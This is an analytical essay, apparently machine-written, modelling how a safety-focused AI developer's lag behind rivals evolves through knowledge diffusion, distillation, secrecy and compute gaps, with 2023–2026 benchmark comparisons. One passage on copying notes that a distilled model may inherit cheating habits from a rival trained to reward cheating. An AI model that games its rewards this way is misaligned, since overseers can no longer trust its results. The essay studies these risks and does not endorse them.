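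The careful developer's net slowdown also depends on whether its rival pauses after a breach. Much of the harm from the July breach fell on Hugging Face and other outsiders, and OpenAI lost time mostly because it chose to stop. A rival that discovered the same breach and kept training would avoid that delay unless customers, courts or a government forced it to pause. In the example, the careful developer's net slowdown would then exceed the original 5%, because it would still be pausing for its own incidents.

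## Can spreading knowledge and cheap imitation keep the gap bounded?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that neither developer learned from the other, so even a small net slowdown kept adding to the careful developer's time lag. Real developers do learn from each other, and the further behind one is, the more it can learn. If copying speeds up as the gap widens, at some point it will fully offset the slowdown, and the gap will stop growing.

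### A gap that stops growing

Let D be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio. D is zero when the two developers are level, and it goes up by 0.69 each time the ratio doubles. The rival's capability grows at a rate g. The careful developer's own research is slower by a fraction s, so without any copying it would grow at (1−s) × g, and D would rise by s × g every month. (A developer whose generations take 10% longer loses about 9% of its speed, so s is slightly smaller here than in the formulas for longer generations.) The diffusion rate δ is the share of D that spreading knowledge closes each month. Together, the two effects give

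dD/dt = s × g − δ × D

The first term is the same however large the gap is, while the second grows with the gap. D therefore rises until the two are equal, and settles at

D = s × g / δ

The time lag is D divided by g, so it settles at

time lag = s / δ

The growth rate cancels out. The table gives the final lag for a few invented values. The capability ratio in brackets assumes a rival that doubles its capability every three months.

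| Loss of research speed | δ = 5% a month | δ = 10% a month | δ = 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months (1.6) | 1 month (1.3) | 0.5 months (1.1) |
| 50% | 10 months (10) | 5 months (3.2) | 2.5 months (1.8) |
| 100% | 20 months (102) | 10 months (10) | 5 months (3.2) |

Without copying, a 10% loss of speed would put the careful developer six months behind after five years and twelve months behind after ten. With δ at 10%, it never falls more than a month behind. The last row shows that even a developer that only copies, with no research of its own, eventually stays a fixed distance behind.

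The lag from a past setback also shrinks over time. With δ at 10%, a developer that pauses for six months ends the pause only 4.5 months behind, because it keeps learning from its rival. If it then works at full speed, the lag halves about every seven months and falls to 12 days after two years.

For a capability sacrifice, it is easier to count in generations:

D = (loss per generation) / (share of the gap closed per generation)

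Suppose the careful developer gives up 10% of each model's capability and every successor inherits the loss. This adds 0.105 to the logarithmic gap D each generation. If copying closes half of the existing gap in each generation, D settles at 0.21, a ratio of 1.23. If copying closes only a tenth, the ratio settles at 2.9. Partly inherited losses give the same ratios, because a model can't inherit a shortfall that its developer has already made up by copying.

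In this equation, any constant diffusion rate above zero eventually stops the gap from growing, but this can take a long time. If δ is only 1% a month, a developer that loses 10% of its speed is 4.5 months behind after five years, not much better than the six months it would have lost without copying. Its lag eventually levels off at ten months.

So a lot depends on δ, and there is no good measurement of it for AI. Gan uses the same kind of equation for a country that trails the leader, with a δ of about 10.6% a month, but chose that number to match a scenario. We can't work out δ from a steady lag either, because the lag gives us only s divided by δ. A developer that stays four months behind might be losing 40% of its speed with δ at 10% a month, or 20% with δ at 5%.

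### What economists know about copying

The idea that a follower can keep up by adopting others' discoveries long predates the AI industry. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) tried to explain why education pays. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner than less-educated ones, and built two models of how such techniques spread.

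In the first model, people use the best technology that was known some years earlier, and education shortens the delay. If AI worked this way and every discovery became common knowledge after twelve months, a careful developer could never be more than twelve months behind, however slowly it worked. This would help little with a mild slowdown, since a developer that loses 10% of its speed takes ten years to fall a year behind.

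Nelson and Phelps considered a fixed delay unrealistic, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when those techniques are more profitable. In their second model, the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best known technology. In the long run, it improves as fast as the best, whatever the level of education, and education affects only the size of the remaining gap. That gap, as a share of the technology in use, is the best technology's growth rate divided by the adoption rate. If the best technology improves by 5% a year and adoption closes 20% of the gap each year, the best stays 25% ahead. The gap shrinks toward zero if the best technology stops improving.

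Their gap is the difference between two levels of technology, whereas D is a logarithm. This hardly matters when the gap is small. With a 10% loss of speed and δ at 10%, their version gives a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.26. But with a 50% loss and δ at 5%, it gives 3.3 instead of 10, because a developer that is far behind has a lot to copy relative to what it already has. It isn't clear which version suits AI better, so even someone who knew s and δ exactly could misjudge a large gap by a factor of three.

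A constant δ may also be too simple. In the model in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995), poorer countries catch up with technological leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing, though only over some range. Copying tends to become more expensive, which slows the followers down. In AI, a plausible reason for this rising cost is that the newest discoveries are the hardest to learn about.

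Suppose a careful developer progresses 10% more slowly than its rival. It can't copy anything from the rival's most recent three months of progress, but it closes 10% of the rest of the gap each month. Copying doesn't help for the first two and a half years, because the developer isn't yet three months behind. During that time the gap grows as it would without copying, so an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would grow forever. Once copying starts, the gap slowly levels off at four months.

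The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues were the first to try to measure how much cheaper it is to copy a product than to invent it. They collected data from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery (Mansfield 1984, *R&D and Innovation*). They counted everything a legal imitator had to pay for, from research to setting up a factory. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long.

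The cost ratio varied widely across products. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, it was below 40% or above 90% for about half of them. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, often because the inventor had know-how that outsiders couldn't easily get. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so the figures for those 14 are the inventors' estimates.

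Patents typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. If AI is similar, a rival's secrecy is a bigger obstacle to a careful developer than the rival's legal rights.

### Does a follower have to repeat every step?

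Mansfield's 70% leads to a less comforting result than the diffusion equation. Suppose the careful developer has to repeat every step its rival took, but each step takes only 70% as long because it knows what to aim for. It can then keep up only if it loses no more than 30% of its speed to alignment. If it loses 10%, it repeats the rival's steps at 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 times the rival's pace, and catches up with whatever it can copy. If it loses 50%, it moves at only about 0.7 times the rival's pace, and the lag grows by more than three months every year without limit. In the diffusion equation, the same 50% loss with δ at 10% led to a lag that stopped growing at five months.

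The two calculations give different results because the diffusion equation assumes that a developer twice as far behind learns twice as much each month. That assumption is reasonable if the developer can skip steps. A developer three generations behind doesn't need to rebuild the two models in between, any more than a new phone company has to start with landlines. It can go straight to the best method it knows of if it has the computers and staff to use it. But it can't skip the experience that comes only from training the intermediate models. We can't estimate how much of AI development depends on such experience from Mansfield's data, because they cover individual products, not chains in which each product helps to create the next.

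### How knowledge spreads between AI developers

Publishing is the cheapest way to spread ideas. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings on AI capabilities, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. In the diffusion equation, this corresponds to a δ so high that the lag is practically zero. But a developer with too few computers might still be unable to train the best model that everyone knew how to build.

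People who change jobs can carry know-how that never appears in a paper. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI research is unusually open, and cites high staff turnover as one way knowledge moves between organisations and countries. This could particularly help a careful developer if researchers prefer careful employers, though the rival can hire its staff too.

Open weights let a follower start from a finished model. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, other developers quickly built many models based on it. A careful developer can use this route only if someone releases or leaks a model better than its own.

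Even when a rival keeps its weights private, a follower can train its own model to imitate the answers of the rival's model. Developers call this distillation. It can transfer skills without revealing how the rival achieved them. OpenAI has claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also hides the full written reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it.

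In practice, followers combine these methods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with an impressive model and the others work out the key advances and reproduce them. It thinks that no advance stays secret forever and that only the time needed to copy it is uncertain.

### Building the next model with the rival's latest one

The last channel exists only because AI helps to build AI. A follower can pay to use the leader's model for its own research. One contributor to an online discussion of recursive self-improvement argued that a follower could even overtake the leader this way. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, and GPT-7 trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would have spent far less than OpenAI because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

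The follower probably wouldn't end up ahead, since OpenAI would also have GPT-8 and would have had it for longer. But a careful developer could benefit without getting ahead. If it can rent its rival's best model to do its research, the weakness of its own model no longer slows down its next generation. Sacrificing capability in one generation would then be closer to a one-time loss, though part of the loss would still carry over if the next model also builds directly on the weaker one.

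But the leader doesn't have to sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one, or one that is very good at only a few things. It could also limit how much outsiders can use its models, which would matter if AI research takes a lot of computing power.

Suppose the rival rents out each model only after using it internally for six months. If its capability doubles every three months, the model it rents out is a quarter as capable as the one it uses internally. A careful developer that is two months behind already has a better model than the rented one, so renting would not help it. A developer that is a year behind would get a research assistant four times as capable as its own. Renting would therefore help only developers that are more than six months behind.

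*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected leading laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal. Only a fifth expected public release, and a few thought it would depend on the company. The sample is small, and interviewees also described pressures against secrecy, since companies want to make money from their best models, insiders leak, and people in the industry like to boast.

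A leader that withholds its model for a long time gives up revenue that could pay for more computers, and someone may steal the weights anyway. A careful developer presumably wouldn't buy stolen weights, but it could benefit if a thief published them. I still expect withholding to become more attractive as research feedback gets stronger, because the model becomes more useful for the leader's own research and rivals gain more from renting it.

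### What secrecy does to the gap

The final lag is s divided by δ, so halving δ doubles the lag. If secrecy cut δ from 10% to 2% a month, a careful developer that loses 10% of its speed would end up five months behind instead of one. A developer that loses 50% would end up 25 months behind instead of five. With capability doubling every three months, a 25-month lead would make its rival more than 300 times as capable.

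Secrecy also changes how a follower has to do research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) observes that whoever holds the best existing solution can improve it in small steps. Everyone else must either refine a worse solution or try to surpass the best one without seeing it, which takes a larger leap and succeeds less often. A follower might then stay behind for a long time and suddenly catch up, so its lag could differ sharply from the smooth curve in the equation.

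*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run. It accepts that some advances may never reach the rest of the industry, because they depend on private data, secret algorithms or a particular company's combination of models and hardware. This would slow down the models that are behind, but the paper's argument that they eventually catch up still holds as long as the rate of shared progress stays above zero.

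In the diffusion equation, the lag keeps growing if some discoveries never spread. Suppose a fifth of the rival's progress comes from permanent secrets, and the careful developer has to match that fifth through its own research at nine-tenths of the rival's speed. The lag from the other four-fifths settles at 0.8 months when δ is 10%, but the lag from the secret fifth grows by 1.2 months every five years. The total is about two months after five years and just over three after ten, which is still far less than with no copying. A secret that leaks after a few years doesn't make the lag grow indefinitely.

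### Faster progress makes the same lag worse

The growth rate affects the ratio but not the lag. If the rival's doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, D doubles, which squares the ratio. A ratio of 1.26 becomes 1.6, which is probably tolerable. A ratio of 10 becomes about 100, although the careful developer is still only ten months behind.

Faster progress can also lengthen the lag if some checks take a fixed amount of time. A two-week check on each generation slows a developer by about 7% when the rival's generations last six months, and by about 32% when they last one month. With δ at 10%, the final lag rises from about three weeks to three months. If each generation multiplies capability by four, the ratio of the rival's capability to the developer's rises from 1.2 to nearly 80.

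This assumes that copying doesn't speed up too. Hiring someone still takes months, however fast the models improve. But AI that speeds up research should also be good at reading papers, testing guesses about a rival's methods and rewriting code, so δ might rise as well. If δ rises in proportion to g, the ratio stays the same and the lag gets shorter. SemiAnalysis claims that open models have taken half as long to catch up with each new generation, which would fit a rising δ, though it measured this with benchmarks it selected itself.

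If δ doesn't keep up, research feedback may overwhelm copying. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates economic competition and finds that the spread of technology helps to shrink early leads in some simulations, while feedback turns even a modest lead into extreme dominance in others.

### Copying can bring back the risks

A careful developer can't always use what it learns from its rivals. If it is behind only because it tests its models for longer, it may be able to use a rival's discoveries once it has tested them. But if it is behind because it refuses to use some training method, it can't close that part of the gap by copying the method without giving up its precaution.

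Suppose a fifth of the rival's progress keeps coming from methods that the careful developer refuses to use, and the developer finds no substitutes. The developer then falls behind by another 12 months every five years, even if everything else spreads instantly. That is ten times as much as in the example with permanent secrets, because there the developer could still make similar discoveries itself. But if the refusal rules out only a single improvement, the resulting gap stays the same size.

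The danger is less obvious when a developer copies a finished model rather than a method. A model trained to imitate a rival's answers may learn bad habits along with skills. If the rival's training rewarded cheating, the careful developer could end up with a model that cheats, despite never having used that training itself. Building on open weights is riskier still, since the developer didn't control the original model's training and may know little about it.

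Renting the rival's model to do research has a similar problem, because the careful developer has no particular reason to trust the model that would be helping to build its next one. It could limit what the rented model may do, but those limits would slow its research and so increase s.

The careful developer also lowers δ by vetting what it copies. If it rejects half of what it could have learned, its final lag doubles, just as it would if the rival became twice as good at keeping secrets. It may also decline to train on a rival's outputs where the rival's terms forbid it. For both reasons, the most careful developer probably copies new models more slowly than the industry as a whole does. Knowledge that is easy to check is an exception. For example, a careful developer can test whether a more efficient way to run a calculation on a chip gives the same answers faster, and can adopt it with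 little risk if it does.

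## Have gaps between AI developers widened in practice?

From 2023 to mid-2026, the gaps that outsiders could measure between AI developers were mostly a matter of months and did not grow steadily. In the second half of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese developers may have started to widen. The published comparisons are between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American developers. Alignment costs caused none of these gaps, but the gaps can still help show whether a developer with a lasting disadvantage keeps falling further behind.

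### How a test score becomes a lag

Many published estimates of lags are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model the single score that best explains its results across benchmarks, accounting for differences in benchmark difficulty. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model then available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

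The measured lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using resampled benchmark results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On the scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but their uncertainty ranges overlap so much that it might pass the 5% test.

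The gap between closed and open models was 8 points in early 2026, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 7. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, the closed models had about 3.4 times the effective compute of the open ones, compared with 2.9 times for the earlier gap. But the 90% range for the recent gap is 7 to 11 points, so the gap may not have grown.

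Over a longer period, the gap seems to have narrowed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. The first highly capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI's first preview of one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported that the gap had narrowed. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data.

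### Different skills, different lags

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking ability by testing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks without help. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may be bad at hacking or bad at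 long projects.

AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking and can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October, a newer open model was available to test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

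These lags are longer than Epoch's four months, perhaps partly because of how developers prepare for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on. A correction that large would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. Epoch itself suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

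### How far China trails the United States

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months in late 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which the developers could not have seen.

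Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, briefly made it seem that China had caught up. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that these benchmarks included no hacking tests or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a set of hard mathematical problems. Using a preliminary index score, scaling01 estimates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months when comparing individual models, or 6.1 months when comparing trend lines.

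News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Yet in late November, the best American model scored 65 on another popular index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower. A percentage depends on the test's scale and on how many easy questions the test contains, so these figures can't be combined to show a trend.

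The best estimate of the lag for autumn 2026 is six to seven months, since several methods give roughly that figure. That estimate may already be out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported on 27 November that the lag could reach nine months, because Chinese developers had lost access to rented American chips and were finding it harder to train on American models' outputs.

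This evidence counts against fast compounding but not slow compounding. A developer working at half its rival's speed, with nothing to copy, would have fallen 21 months behind in the three and a half years from the start of 2023. Chinese developers fell much less far behind, despite having far fewer computers. But a developer whose generations took 10% longer would have lost less than four months. The lag Epoch reports for Chinese models has varied between four and fourteen months, so a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed.

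### Seven weeks at the top

The gaps between the leading American companies are so small that the lead changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

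In some of these changes, a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies since March 2023. Other changes may be noise. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 0.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, but the uncertainty range of each score is more than ten points wide.

Even so, a company that loses the lead can evidently get it back. A single two-week delay, like OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, is less than a third of the time a company typically holds the lead. A rival might take the lead during the delay, but the delayed company would probably have lost it soon anyway.

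A small delay in every generation can go unnoticed for years when the lead changes often. If each generation takes 10% longer, a developer falls seven weeks behind after about 18 months. Over the 28 months in which the lead changed 17 times, it would have lost two and a half months. It would probably have led less often, but nobody could have told whether its slower pace or bad luck was responsible. If each generation took 50% longer, it would have lost more than nine months and probably stopped leading altogether.

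Individual companies' growth rates don't suggest that caution has slowed any of them much. scaling01 fitted a trend line to each company's index scores. Anthropic, which bears many of the alignment costs described earlier, gained 18.1 points a year even with Mythos Preview excluded, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. If both rates continued, Anthropic would gain about three months on OpenAI each year. However, we don't know how fast Anthropic would have improved without its safeguards, and each company has too few models for a reliable trend.

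### What it costs to reach a level that others have reached

A follower can stay close to the leader only if matching a level of AI capability takes much less computing power than reaching it first. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match a level that someone has already reached. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume a much smaller threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

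The figures differ partly because they can describe different things. A gain of three times a year is meant to measure improvements in methods. A catch-up rate also includes anything else that makes an earlier level of performance easier to reach, such as training on data written by a stronger model or tuning a small model to tests that are now widely known.

The estimated rate of efficiency gains also depends on which models are compared, as two pairs in Epoch AI's data show. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the computing power and scored seven points higher. With the extra points converted into effective compute, that is a gain of about fivefold a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an eighth of the computing power. Annualized, that would be an absurd gain of almost 4,000-fold. An efficient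 developer can need an eighth of the computing power that a wasteful one needs at the same time, so dividing such a difference by a few months gives a meaningless rate.

We can check the estimates against the lag between China and the United States, because 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Suppose a follower has a fixed fraction of the leader's computing power, and both quadruple theirs every year, as in Gan's model. The follower reaches a capability level the leader reached earlier once its own growth and the fall in the computing power needed for that level together make up the difference. The table gives the resulting lags.

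| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Lag with a tenth of the leader's | Lag with a sixteenth of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 6 months |

The observed lag of six to seven months fits the high estimates much better than the low one. This is only a rough check, since no single model uses all of a country's computing power. The check is also not independent, because estimates of catch-up progress have to be based on fast followers like the Chinese developers.

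As in Gan's model, these lags stay constant only while the follower's computing power grows as fast as the leader's.

### How much of the catching up is copying

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. With 16 times the computing power, the United States should be about 13 months ahead of China. The actual lead is about half that, and the think tank attributes the difference to distillation. If this is right, copying the outputs of American models shortens the lead by about six months.

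Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

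*Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation could let a developer reach similar capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin and varies by test. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs kept most of R1's mathematical ability but less of its scientific knowledge. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% and 49.1% on the same tests.

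Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's own training. To learn to reason in many settings, a model still has to practise by trial and error, so the follower has to build its own training environments. Other forms of copying take time too. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

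American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on hacking and found it far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense if closed models refuse most hacking requests, because a follower would then learn little about hacking from their outputs. A follower that relies on distillation would be closest to the leader in the capabilities the leader offers customers without restriction.

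American developers have been trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American models hide their full reasoning. The think tank calculates that stopping distillation completely would double the lag from about six and a half months to 13. A careful developer that chose not to train on its rivals' outputs would give up the same advantage, but with more computing power than the Chinese developers, it would need that advantage less.

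### What public scores leave out

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and in a race where AI builds AI, the model that researchers use internally matters more than the one on sale. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Claude Fable 5, the related model that ordinary customers could use, came out in June, 15 weeks after staff first had access. The lag between public releases could therefore understate the real gap by more than three months if the follower releases its own models immediately.

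This also means some safety work makes a leader's advantage look smaller than it is. scaling01 thinks the true gap with China could be a month larger than it appears because American laboratories do more thorough safety testing.

Tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish the leading models. If one model answers 98% of the questions correctly and another 96%, the difference looks trivial even if the better model is far stronger on problems outside the test. Epoch's index can reduce this problem by giving more weight to harder benchmarks, but only while hard benchmarks exist.

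These gaps are also a poor guide to alignment costs because the followers have far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. A developer that gave up a tenth of its computing power for alignment would be at a far smaller disadvantage. Under the table's assumptions, with efficiency tripling every year, it would stay only about two weeks behind. But the table assumes that the developer's disadvantage never grows, so it doesn't cover cases where weaker models also slow down the developer's research.

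### Has automated research begun to widen the gaps?

If AI models were already speeding up AI research substantially, the companies with the best internal models would pull away from followers even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. *Keeping up with the GPTs* called this possible within a few years, but in April 2026 it described the gains from AI research assistants as noticeable at most.

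Some later figures would fit a widening gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded scores of 60 for the best closed model and 51 for the best open one on the Artificial Analysis index in June. By late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 18 points, up from 9. But Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in between, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added.

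The leading models also seem to have improved faster than before. The best score in Epoch's data was about 159 in late April, and Globaia later put the record at 174. At 14 points a year, that rise would take more than a year, but it took at most about eight months. Part of the rise could come from revisions to the index, which Epoch recalculates as new benchmark results arrive.

If Chinese developers had sped up equally, they would have fallen further behind in points but not in months. They also lost access to rented chips and found distillation harder at about the same time, which could explain why they may have fallen further behind that autumn even without automated research. The chief executive of Zhipu AI had suggested even before April that the gap might be widening.

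Comparing American companies with one another would be a better test, because they have similar access to chips and much more computing power than their Chinese competitors. If one of them led for much longer than seven weeks, and its lead kept growing without a matching advantage in computing power, research feedback would be a more likely explanation. That had not happened by July 2026, because the lead had changed hands too often.

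## How long can a careful leader go slower before it is overtaken?

A developer that starts ahead of its rival can use part of its lead for alignment. It can stop for some months, or work more slowly for years, and still be in front. How long it can delay depends on where the rival's progress comes from. A rival that does all its own research keeps its speed whatever the leader does, but one that mostly copies the leader has less to copy if the leader slows down.

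In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models this for a leading country and a following one, and the equations work equally well for two companies. The follower's speed is

a + δ × G

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the diffusion rate. Copying helped the careful developer when it was behind, but here it helps the rival. The simplest version keeps a and δ constant, and we can then measure everything in months of progress at the pace both developers kept before the leader slowed down.

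### How long the leader can stop

Suppose the rival stays six months behind (G = 6) and gets about a fifth of its progress from its own research (a ≈ 0.2) and the rest from copying. Then δ is 0.132.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δ × G. After t months, what remains of an initial gap G is

(G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The rival draws level when this reaches zero, which gives

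catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

Here u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example u is 3.9, and the catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months.

The leader can therefore stop for twelve months before the rival catches up, twice as long as its six-month lead suggests. In the first six months the rival covers about two-thirds of the distance. By then it has much less left to copy, so its speed has fallen by more than half and the last third takes another six months. If the rival copied nothing, it would draw level after six months.

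The 12 months, however, are an assumption. Gan takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. From these figures, Gan calculates how much of the rival's progress must come from copying. The share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly.

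### How far the leader can slow down

A leader that keeps working at a reduced speed ν adds to the gap while the rival reduces it. The gap then changes at a rate of ν − a − δ × G and moves towards

(ν − a) / δ

If the leader's pace, ν, is at least as high as the pace of the rival's own research, a, this level is zero or above and the rival never overtakes. If ν is lower than a, the level is negative and the rival eventually overtakes unless development ends first. The leader can therefore move more slowly than the rival does overall without being overtaken. In the example, it can slow to about 20% of its former pace.

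The leader's safety margin still shrinks, because a smaller gap takes less time to close. This table gives the long-run catch-up time, calculated from Gan's formulas for the same example.

| Leader's speed, compared with before | Long-run catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months |
| 90% | 11.2 months |
| 80% | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 6.8 months |
| 30% | 2.9 months |
| 10% | none: the rival overtakes after 16 months |

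A leader that halves its speed takes a while to lose its margin. Its catch-up time is still 9.6 months after six months, 8.2 months after a year and 7.1 months after two years.

A careful developer that starts ahead has less reason to worry about compounding. With a permanent 10% slowdown, it loses less than a month of catch-up time, after which the loss stops growing. The slowdown also slows the rival, since most of the rival's progress comes from the leader. The AI Futures Project uses the same argument for slowing American companies even without an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced methods to steal.

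But the result depends on how much the rival copies. The lowest safe speed equals the share of the rival's progress that comes from its own research, which is 6% for Gan's four-month lead, 20% for the six-month lead and 42% for the eight-month lead. A longer lead leaves less room to slow down in these cases because Gan keeps the catch-up time at 12 months in all three, and a rival that can close a longer lead in the same time must be doing more of the research itself.

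If the rival copies nothing, the baseline calculation applies, and a 10% slowdown uses up a six-month lead in about five years.

The leader can gain time by slowing the rival. In the six-month example, cutting either the rival's own research speed or the diffusion rate by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Secrecy slows diffusion, so it helps a careful developer that is ahead, though it hurts one that is behind. In Gan's fuller model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as limits on chip exports might, raises it to 13.3. Gan doesn't consider what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

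### Growing computing power shortens the time

The fuller model does not assume constant speeds. It covers the period from an AI that can do all machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. As in Gan's other papers, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. By the end, better AI also makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power.

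Gan again starts the rival six months behind, with a catch-up time of 12 months. To fit those two figures, the rival's own research has to run at 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally good models. The leader normally uses half of its computing power for research. It could cut that share to about 0.86% without losing its lead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the rival would overtake it after about 20 months.

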